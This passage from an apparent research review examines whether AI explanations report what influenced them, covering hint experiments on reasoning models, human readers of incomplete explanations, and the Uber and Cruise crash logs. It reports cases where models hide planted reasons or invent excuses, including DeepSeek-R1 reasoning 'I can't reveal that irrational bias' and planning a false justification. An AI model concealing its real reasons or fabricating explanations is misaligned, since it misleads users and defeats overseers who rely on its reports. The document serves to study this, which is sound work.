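Presence checks depend on a list of facts to check, and making that list is harder than using it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ability to judge single items with their ability to list all the correct ones, using tasks with a known complete answer. In one task, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the smallest model in the main comparison scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48.

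Asking a model to review a finished list doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and found that models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. When the same model proposed more candidates and then verified them, the results were no better than its first attempt.

Reasoning helps if a simple rule determines what belongs on the list. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to almost nothing. The same models could also write the rule as a short program that produced a nearly perfect list. But when the models had to write code tests from a prose description, reasoning did not reliably close the gap. No simple rule determines what a medical note or an explanation should mention, so writing one is probably more like writing the code tests.

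The clinical pipeline avoids some of this difficulty because the model only has to extract facts from the transcript, but this also limits what the pipeline can find. If the doctor never asked about allergies, the transcript has no allergy fact to extract. If the model lists a fact but underrates its importance, the pipeline won't flag its absence. Severity is hard to judge even with a written standard. A physician author graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical. All ten seemed clinically relevant, but the physician at first agreed with only one of the ratings, then with six after seeing more context.

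A list of facts written by a similar model may omit the same things as the system under review. If both were trained on the same seven X-ray findings, the list will leave out Paget's disease too, and the report will pass every check. The clinical benchmark has a milder form of this problem, because the same model wrote both the answer key and the pipeline's list of facts. Fox and colleagues answer that a simpler method, which used different prompts and another model to extract the facts, scored about the same on omission pairs. This makes it less likely that the pipeline succeeds only by repeating the answer key, but it doesn't show that the two models miss different things.

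Outside information can expose some of the gaps. Chen and colleagues discarded every set of code tests that rejected a program already known to be correct. The share of correct programs rejected fell from between 58% and 92% to at most 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. An overseer could similarly test explanations on cases where the important cause is already known, by checking whether the explanation lists it.

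## Experiments on influences that language models do not report

Researchers can also use planted causes to test how language models explain their own answers. They plant a hint in the prompt instead of a hospital tag in an X-ray, and the explanation is usually the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation leaves it out, the reason can't be that the model failed to perceive the hint.

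### Hints and written reasoning

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Young asked each question with and without a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. The hinted option was always wrong. If a model answered B without the hint and D with it, Young counted the hint as an influence, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning openly depended on it. Five kinds of hint produced 10,276 switches, and the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of them.

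| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
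| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor said", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods' results differ most in the cases involving the professor. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time but often presented the answer as the result of their own analysis, without revealing that the professor's statement had decided it.

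Part of the low figure for earlier conversations may be due to switches that happened by chance. In those cases, the reasoning is correct not to mention the hint, because the hint had no effect. Young also moved the hinted option to first place without adding any text, and this produced 186 switches in the same number of runs. If about as many switches happened by chance with every hint, they would make up 29% of the 650 switches in the first row but only 6% of the 3,232 in the last. Without them, the rate in the first row would be about 50%.

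The acknowledgment rate also varied by model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues had found 39% for it in 2025. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. These rates are therefore most useful for comparing models or hints within one study.

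People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also used keywords and found that where responses mention the hint depends on the type of hint. When a professor's opinion had changed the answer, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both places and 2.4% in neither. For hints about the model's own earlier answer, 72.2% mentioned the hint only in the reasoning.

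### Whether the model could have reported the hint

A switch shows that a hint had an effect, but the model might still not have interpreted the hint in a way it could describe. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested interpretation separately in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. Their cues revealed a user's preferences, such as political views relevant to a county board's vote on resettling refugees. They showed 11 models each cue on its own and asked which of two sides it pointed to. Every model was right more than 80% of the time.

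They then ran 15 models on the full task and measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Every model stated this 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary gave the preference directly. The difficulty of reading raw material doesn't fully explain this second gap, because models still stated the decision 13 to 14 points more often with summaries than with raw material they had rated equally clear.

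Some explanations may not mention the cue because it did not influence the answer. Each topic had two opposing sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. Still, fewer answers matched the preference when the cue came from a tool, so coincidences may make up a larger share of those matches.

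When a system prompt told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the difference between how often they silently adopted cues from tools and from user messages shrank for seven models and grew for four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because those models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most seven points.

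Researchers can also look for the hint in the model's activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,950th. The model couldn't do this unaided, but it succeeded when the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked whether it had used any shortcuts, its replies did not reveal the hint, but a decoder trained to answer questions about the model's activations did. The activations therefore contained information that the model left out of its replies, although the words "top-secret" may have encouraged the model to withhold it.

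Asking the model a follow-up question is simpler and doesn't require access to its activations. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses this method to divide silent cases into those where the model then admits following the hint and those where it denies doing so. An admission suggests that the model could have reported the hint all along, but it may also be a guess prompted by the question. A denial could mean that the model is withholding the information or doesn't have it.

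The hint experiments rule out the possibility that the model failed to read the hint, but the model may still be unaware of the hint's effect on its answer. The prompt contains the professor's opinion but not the answer the model would have given without it. The experimenters know that answer because they ran the model both with and without the opinion. To report the influence, the model has to work out how it would have answered if the opinion had been absent.

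### Planting the reason itself

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided part of this difficulty by planting the reason for a decision in the model's reasoning. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a first-person sentence into the reasoning that stated a decision to leave Einstein out and gave a reason. In the extreme version, the reason was hatred of humans. In the plausible version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model had continued from there and written its list, they asked it why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

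They ran 50 such requests 100 times for each model and each kind of reason. Without the inserted sentence, more than 99% of lists included the expected item.

| Model | Lists that still included the item: extreme reason | Lists that still included the item: plausible reason | Replies that disclosed the extreme reason | Replies that disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
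| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They classified a reply as fabricated if it gave a different specific reason, such as that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century. They classified it as evasive if it gave no specific reason, as in a reply noting that there are many great scientists to choose from. Fabricated and evasive replies made up 82% to 99% of replies when the inserted reason was extreme and 29% to 86% when it was plausible.

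The disclosure rates may be too low, because the researchers report a reply for every list, apparently including those that still named the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the plausible reason in up to about 63% of the cases where it left the item out, but extreme reasons in at most 7%.

In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the follow-up question referred back to the hatred of humans. It then included the sentence "I can't reveal that irrational bias" and a plan for an academic-sounding excuse. This is clear evidence of withholding, since the real reason appears immediately before the false one. In a second conversation, the reasoning described the omission as a deliberate provocation and never mentioned hatred, so a monitor reading it might not notice anything wrong.

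The set-up may have encouraged concealment, because in both conversations a system prompt told the model that its reasoning was private and the user could not see it without permission. The models also had good reason to avoid repeating hateful text, which may be why all three disclosed plausible reasons more often.

### Incomplete or false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to the hint experiments. They argue that any written account of a large computation has to leave things out, so an account that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. In their own version of the test, at least 80% of the accounts from three small models did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then examined whether the accounts that omitted the hint were still related to the decision.

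One test replaced the model's whole account of its reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the account had contributed to it. This happened for more than 20% of the accounts that did not mention the hint in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one. Another test combined the original question, without the hint, with the account the model had written when the hint was present. The professor's opinion still had an effect, although neither the question nor the account mentioned it, so the hint had evidently shaped the account. An overseer could find a flaw in such an account, but could not learn from it why the model had argued for that answer.

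Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a hint missing from one account would appear in others. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses drawn from them mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 40 responses remain and four mention the hint. A single response then mentions it 10% of the time, but a set of 16 includes at least one mention 88% of the time. The result is very different if the same number of mentions is concentrated in a few questions:

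| Mentions among 40 responses to each question | faithful@1 | faithful@4 | faithful@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four for every question | 10% | 36% | 88% |
| All 40 for one question in ten, none for the others | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| None for any question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With two other hints, a metadata tag containing the answer and black squares marking it, all three models' scores barely changed as k increased. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor is incompleteness, and that whether these models can mention a hint in an explanation depends on the type of hint.

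The steep curve shows that Gemma could report the professor's influence on most questions. But it is also consistent with Gemma omitting the professor from about nine in ten accounts, and an overseer usually reads only one. As the researchers acknowledge, the curve doesn't show whether the hint shaped every response or only those that mention it. Only 36% of the mentions their judge flagged were real, and the chance of at least one false mention grows with the number of samples. If a judge wrongly flagged a mention in 5% of accounts, faithful@16 would be 56% even if no account mentioned the hint.

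A flat curve near zero suggests that sampling more accounts won't help, as we would expect if the model had no access to the hint's influence when writing its account. But the curve would look just as flat for a model that mentions the hint once in 1,000 accounts, since it would reach only 1.6% at k = 16. The model may also have access but have learned in training a strong tendency not to discuss such things. This seems quite likely for the metadata tag, because it is ordinary text in the prompt and Young's models often acknowledged a similar one. The larger Qwen-3-32B, which writes longer reasoning, also produced rising curves for all three types of hint. Lack of access is more plausible for the black squares, since a model could learn to copy a pattern from marked examples without representing it as a reason. To find out whether a model has access, researchers would need to ask it directly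 and examine its activations, as in the test with prime numbers.

### What explanations let an observer predict

Hint experiments test whether an explanation mentions one particular cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether explanations are useful more generally, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain, is

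(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of errors that explanations correct, so an increase in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Roughly nine-tenths of this benefit doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the average gain for each family of models fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from between 30% and 36%. The advantage of a model's own explanation is small but consistent, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

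Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictor models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it preferred not to intervene actively. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which revealed an influence of gender that its explanation had left out.

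In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe such a second case themselves. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, predicted things like whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education. The researchers collected predictions for every combination of inputs, so they knew which changes would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model for a change that would reverse its prediction, and tested the altered case in a new conversation.

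On the income task, 97% of the proposed changes reversed the prediction, but they were usually much larger than necessary. To get a high price prediction for a house, for example, o3 chose the largest house available 46% of the time. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change in only 2.9% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models found it in 14.9% of cases, but most of their proposals were too small. On the income task, only 36% reversed the prediction.

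In a separate test, o3 compared the sizes of changes perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no attempt to predict the model's own response. When they instructed it to do so, the share of changes that worked rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. This supports the idea that a model may read a hint and still fail to detect that the hint changed its answer, because detecting this also requires predicting its own response to the prompt without the hint.

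The two papers, both with Mayne as first author, have compatible findings. Suppose a model predicts heart disease whenever systolic blood pressure is above 133, and explains that the patient's pressure is high. An observer can use this explanation to predict the model's answers for patients at 110 and 160. But the model would have to know that its threshold is 133 to name the smallest change that would reverse its answer. The 2026 study grouped numbers such as age into broad bands, so predictors rarely needed such precision. The 2025 study used values as fine as single years of age. The 2026 study also tested newer models and gave credit for any improvement over predictions made without an explanation.

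## Experiments with people who read incomplete explanations

An incomplete explanation does less harm if its reader allows for what may be missing. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether readers do this comes from research on cars that won't start, done before modern AI. More recent studies tested doctors who worked with AI results or AI-drafted text.

### A fault tree with missing branches

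A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment that they had published two years earlier and that used a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh category covered "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

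Of these students, 93 saw the full tree and 29 saw one without the starting system, ignition system and mischief branches. Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change how often cars fail for that reason, so the second group should have put the share of the missing branches under "other". The table compares the second group's answers with two figures calculated from the full-tree group's estimates.

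| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree, allowing for the missing branches | Shortened tree, if the missing causes never occurred | Students' answers for the shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |

The students answered almost exactly as if the missing causes never occurred, even though the instructions had told them that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. In terms of the formula for silence, they treated the tree as certain to list any cause that exists. In Adebayo's dog-breed study, a general warning helped only the participants who also saw concept scores.

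Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They should have put 61.1% under "other" but put only 22.7% there, although the missing branches included the battery, which the full-tree group considered the most common cause.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree put 6.0% under "other". The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% there, when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues' description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. This difference is uncertain because the groups were so small, and even the mechanics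 didn't move more than half of the missing share into "other".

Removing large parts of the tree also had little effect on how complete people judged it to be. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of the chance that a car would fail to start for any reason than people who saw the full tree. An incomplete list can therefore lower a reader's estimate of the total risk and shift blame onto the causes it names. The same could happen to an overseer who reads a short list of the ways an AI system might fail, although these experiments were only about cars.

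### Why the readers didn't correct for the gap

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested whether trust in whoever drew the tree could explain why the students kept "other" low. If they trusted that person to include every important cause, they had good reason to treat a missing branch as evidence that the cause was rare. The experiment varied how credible the story behind the tree was. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain, but credibility accounted for none of the underestimation.

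The main reason was availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples of it come to mind easily. The word "battery" brings to mind flat batteries and corroded terminals, while "all other problems" brings to mind very little. Ambiguity made the problem worse in some cases, because people can count a missing cause under a listed branch if the boundaries are unclear. The readers seem mostly to have failed to think about the causes missing from the tree, rather than to have drawn a mistaken conclusion from their absence.

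One remedy, having readers think of further causes before they make an estimate, can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who listed more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who listed fewer. Listing many causes felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were uncommon.

The effect of listing further causes depended on how much people knew about the subject. Those who knew little relied on how easy it felt to list causes, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. People with more knowledge were also less biased to begin with, though they still didn't adjust fully. The remedy therefore seems better suited to specialists. It is probably better to ask lay readers for a few further causes than for a long list.

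### Cancers that an AI called normal

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an AI misses a cancer. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each X-ray and the experimenter read the result aloud.

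The researchers had chosen the results themselves, without using an AI. They made the results wrong for 12 X-rays, labelling four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. They told the radiologists that each program scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented results did score that high.

In one of the three AI sessions, the radiologists believed that the AI results would not be saved, and in the other two they believed that the results would be saved. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth had guessed that the study might be about the radiologists' behaviour.

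| Session | Missed cancers, among the four labelled normal | Needless follow-up, among the eight healthy patients labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept, no boxes | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted, no boxes | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

An AI's wrong "normal" result led radiologists to miss cancers that they had almost always caught without the AI. But a wrong "abnormal" result changed their decisions at least as much, even though they could check whether the supposed lesion was there. These figures provide no evidence that an AI's omissions mislead readers more than its false alarms do.

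The estimates for missed cancers are rough. Five radiologists each read four cancers, which makes only 20 readings per session, so a single miss would be 5%. The percentages come from a statistical model of those readings. The 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 16.0% for the session without AI and 9.4% to 39.6% for the session with boxes.

The lower miss rate with boxes is surprising because the four missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other X-rays, leaving them more attention for those labelled normal. However, the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to only two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times, so practice could explain some of the difference. Practice can't easily explain why misses rose after the first session, since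 it should have reduced them.

An earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, summarised by Bernstein and colleagues, comes closer to testing the effect of omission alone. It used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers without the software recognised the cancer 46% of the time, while readers with it did so only 21% of the time. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill. The cancers were also hard to spot, since even the unaided readers missed more than half of them.

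### What "normal" should have been worth

Some of the extra misses may have been reasonable. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, four of the 41 X-rays that the supposed AI labelled normal showed cancer. For a reader who knew this but had not seen the X-ray, a "normal" label would have lowered the chance of cancer from 50% to about 10%.

An ideal reader would combine the AI's report with what they saw in the X-ray. With these error rates, "normal" divides the odds of cancer by about nine. A radiologist who thought from the image that cancer was 80% likely should lower that to about 30%, which is still ample reason for a CT scan. One who started at 30% should go down to about 4% and might sensibly decide against a scan. This assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to how suspicious an X-ray looks to a radiologist. The radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 5 but did not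 state a probability of cancer, so nobody can tell how many of their changed decisions were mistakes in reasoning.

It is also unfair to judge the readers only by the 12 X-rays the AI got wrong, because on the other 78 they were more accurate with the AI's results than without them.

The differences between the AI sessions are better evidence of a reasoning error. The labels were identical in all three, and whether a hospital saves a label has no bearing on whether the patient is ill, so an ideal reader would have ignored whether it was saved. But the radiologists ordered needless follow-up more often when they thought the results would be kept. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels safer in case of a lawsuit. The corresponding difference in missed cancers, 33.0% against 26.7%, was not statistically significant.

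Radiologists can easily get into the habit of relying on "normal" in ordinary practice, where cancer is much rarer. If one patient in 100 had cancer, about one in every 900 patients that an AI with the same error rates called normal would have it. A radiologist who signed off all of them without looking would nearly always be right. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this habit with a busy session in which the AI marks nothing on a mammogram, the radiologist quickly signs the report as negative, and a small tumour goes unnoticed.

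One precaution is to have radiologists read each mammogram before they see the AI's marks, as they did in a screening trial that Conti and colleagues review. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The AI also decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so the trial doesn't show how much the order of reading contributed. It does show that any harm from the AI's omissions was smaller than the benefit of what it found.

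In all these studies, the software was supposed to look for the disease it missed. The software that called the pelvis with Paget's disease "normal" was not supposed to look for that disease, so its result should have left the odds of Paget's unchanged. A reader who divided those odds by nine would be making a much larger mistake than anyone who trusted the sham lung-cancer results. Neither the chest X-ray experiment nor the mammography study tested whether radiologists respond differently when software misses a disease it was supposed to look for and when it doesn't mention one it was never meant to detect.

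### Omissions that people do notice

Readers catch some omissions. In a study of AI-drafted messages by Biro and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians were about as good at catching omissions as factual errors, but they missed most of both.

Suppose that 15% of drafts omit something important, and that a physician catches between a quarter and a third of these omissions, as in that study, and never raises a false alarm. A draft that passes review then still has a 10.5% to 11.7% chance of an important omission. The two better automated methods for clinical notes left similar chances, 10.6% and 12.0%. A human reviewer's signature should therefore reassure an overseer only slightly, at least if the catch rates for planted errors carry over to real ones.

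Physicians who use AI summaries in their own work also report omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

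These physicians may have had an advantage over the students with the fault tree, because a doctor who reads a summary with a question in mind is checking whether a specific item is present. A doctor who wants to know which blood thinner a patient takes, for example, will notice if the summary leaves it out. Omissions unrelated to the doctor's questions are easier to overlook. We can't tell from the comments how often that happened, because the physicians could comment only on omissions they noticed.

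### Giving readers something to check

If people miss omissions mainly because the missing item doesn't come to mind, software could help by listing items that might be missing. Some evidence suggests that a person can then judge them. Fox and colleagues had a physician review ten notes on which their pipeline of presence checks and an ordinary AI judge had reached opposite conclusions. The physician, who did not know which method had reached which conclusion, agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The sample is small, and the physician was one of the study's authors.

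The drawback is the amount of extra reading. *CARE* (2026) presents software that shows the reader sentences from the source that a medical summary may have wrongly left out. Its developers set it to keep the average share of omissions it fails to show below 15%. The results depended heavily on the length of the source:

| | Doctor–patient conversations | Hospital discharge records |
|---|---|---|
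| Sentences in the source, on average | 51 | 358 |
| Sentences shown to the reader, on average | 15 | 236 |
| Share of omissions not shown, on average | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Documents with at least one omission not shown | 11.9% | 93.6% |

Checking about 15 sentences for a conversation seems manageable. For a discharge record, the reader would have to check two-thirds of the source, and the software would still miss at least one omission in nearly every document. A clinician with time for that might do better to read the whole record.

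## Investigations of accidents and incidents

Clinicians rarely have time to check an AI summary against the whole record, but accident investigators can spend months on a single event. They can compare a system's account with camera footage, phone records and the road. For an automated vehicle, that account is usually an event log. Software writes it during the drive, so nobody can tailor it to the outcome, but its entries come from the same representation that controls the vehicle.

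### The log of the Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash largely from the car's log.

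The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software gave each object it detected one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and the object's tracking history, which consisted of its previously detected positions. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of driving along it. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

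These are the entries for the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
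| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each new label left the software with only one of her positions, and it needed at least two to work out her speed and direction. When she kept the label of vehicle or bicycle long enough for the software to record more positions, it predicted that she would stay in the lane next to the car, because vehicles and bicycles normally travel along a lane.

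The "pedestrian" label would probably have helped. The software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, but it could predict that they would cross if it detected their movement and kept labeling them as pedestrians.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. It alerted the human operator in the driver's seat only after that second, and planned to slow down gradually because it was not designed to brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

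The logged speeds and the software's braking limits allow a rough estimate of how the delay affected the car's ability to stop in time. When the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 163 feet from the collision point and could have stopped in about 137 feet. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed about 130 feet and had only 73. This estimate ignores any lag in the brakes, but it suggests that a correct prediction even halfway through the sequence might have been enough to avoid the collision.

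According to the log, the radar detected the woman more than five seconds before the collision, so the loss did not occur at the input. The software's representation lost her movement each time her label changed. The vocabulary contributed because the labels the software assigned her came with the wrong goals, although the right label was available. The report also failed, because the software detected the emergency a full second before it alerted the operator.

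Throughout the trip, the system reported no sensor or system failure, because the sensors were working and the software was designed to discard an object's history when it relabelled the object. An overseer who looked only for fault messages would have found nothing wrong, but reading the labels in order would at least have shown that the software kept changing its classification. That is more warning than the X-ray reader gave when it labelled the pelvis with Paget's disease "normal".

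### What investigators needed from outside the log

No entry in the log is labeled "pedestrian". Investigators could tell the labels were wrong only because other evidence showed who had been on the road. The log also doesn't record why the software never chose "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Even the accurate entries are easy to misread. In the last few seconds before the emergency, the car slowed from 44.8 to 43.2 mph because it was approaching a junction where its route turned right. Someone who saw only the speeds might conclude that it was reacting to the woman.

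The driving log does not record the official probable cause. The NTSB concluded that the operator failed to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. A separate camera facing the operator showed that she looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds. Records indicated that her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

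The investigators also examined whether the car's original safety equipment could have prevented the crash. The Volvo had automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The module that would have recorded the braking system's activity contained no data, so Volvo ran a simulation with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

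Outside evidence can also be incomplete. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video from the forward-facing camera suggested. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that no driver could have avoided her. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

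Another Volvo system, which was still switched on, provides a small example of loss at the vocabulary. It tightens the driver's seat belt when repeated jolts and rolling indicate that the car has run off the road. It tightened the belt 1.7 seconds after the impact, although the car was still on the road. The NTSB traced the signal to a second contact between the car and the woman. The system had registered this disturbance, but the function that responded could only classify it as a car leaving the road.

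### The side collision in the Cruise case

A similar misinterpretation had much worse consequences in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024) reconstructs a timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two external reports that Cruise had commissioned.

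The taxi's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. It stopped tracking her two seconds before the taxi hit her and last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. After that, it still detected something in the space ahead, which was enough to make the taxi brake. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

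The software then classified the collision using tracking data from just before the impact, when the taxi's body was hiding much of the woman from the lidar. It recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her first.

This mattered because the type of collision determined what the taxi did next. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software would either pull over or stay still, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it chose to pull over. Koopman notes that the taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, partly because of a mapping error. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

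A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so they had no effect on the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion and caused wheel slip. In response to the slip, the software switched to a restricted mode and stopped the taxi without identifying a person. Without that response, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

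If software had turned this record into a paragraph, it would have written roughly that the taxi was in a side collision, pulled over to clear the road, lost traction and stopped. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and the account is consistent. It is wrong because the first step is wrong and the software never used the later evidence to revise it. The wheel slip could have been caused by a trapped person, but also by a slippery road or a damaged wheel. An overseer who checked only for consistency would have accepted the account.

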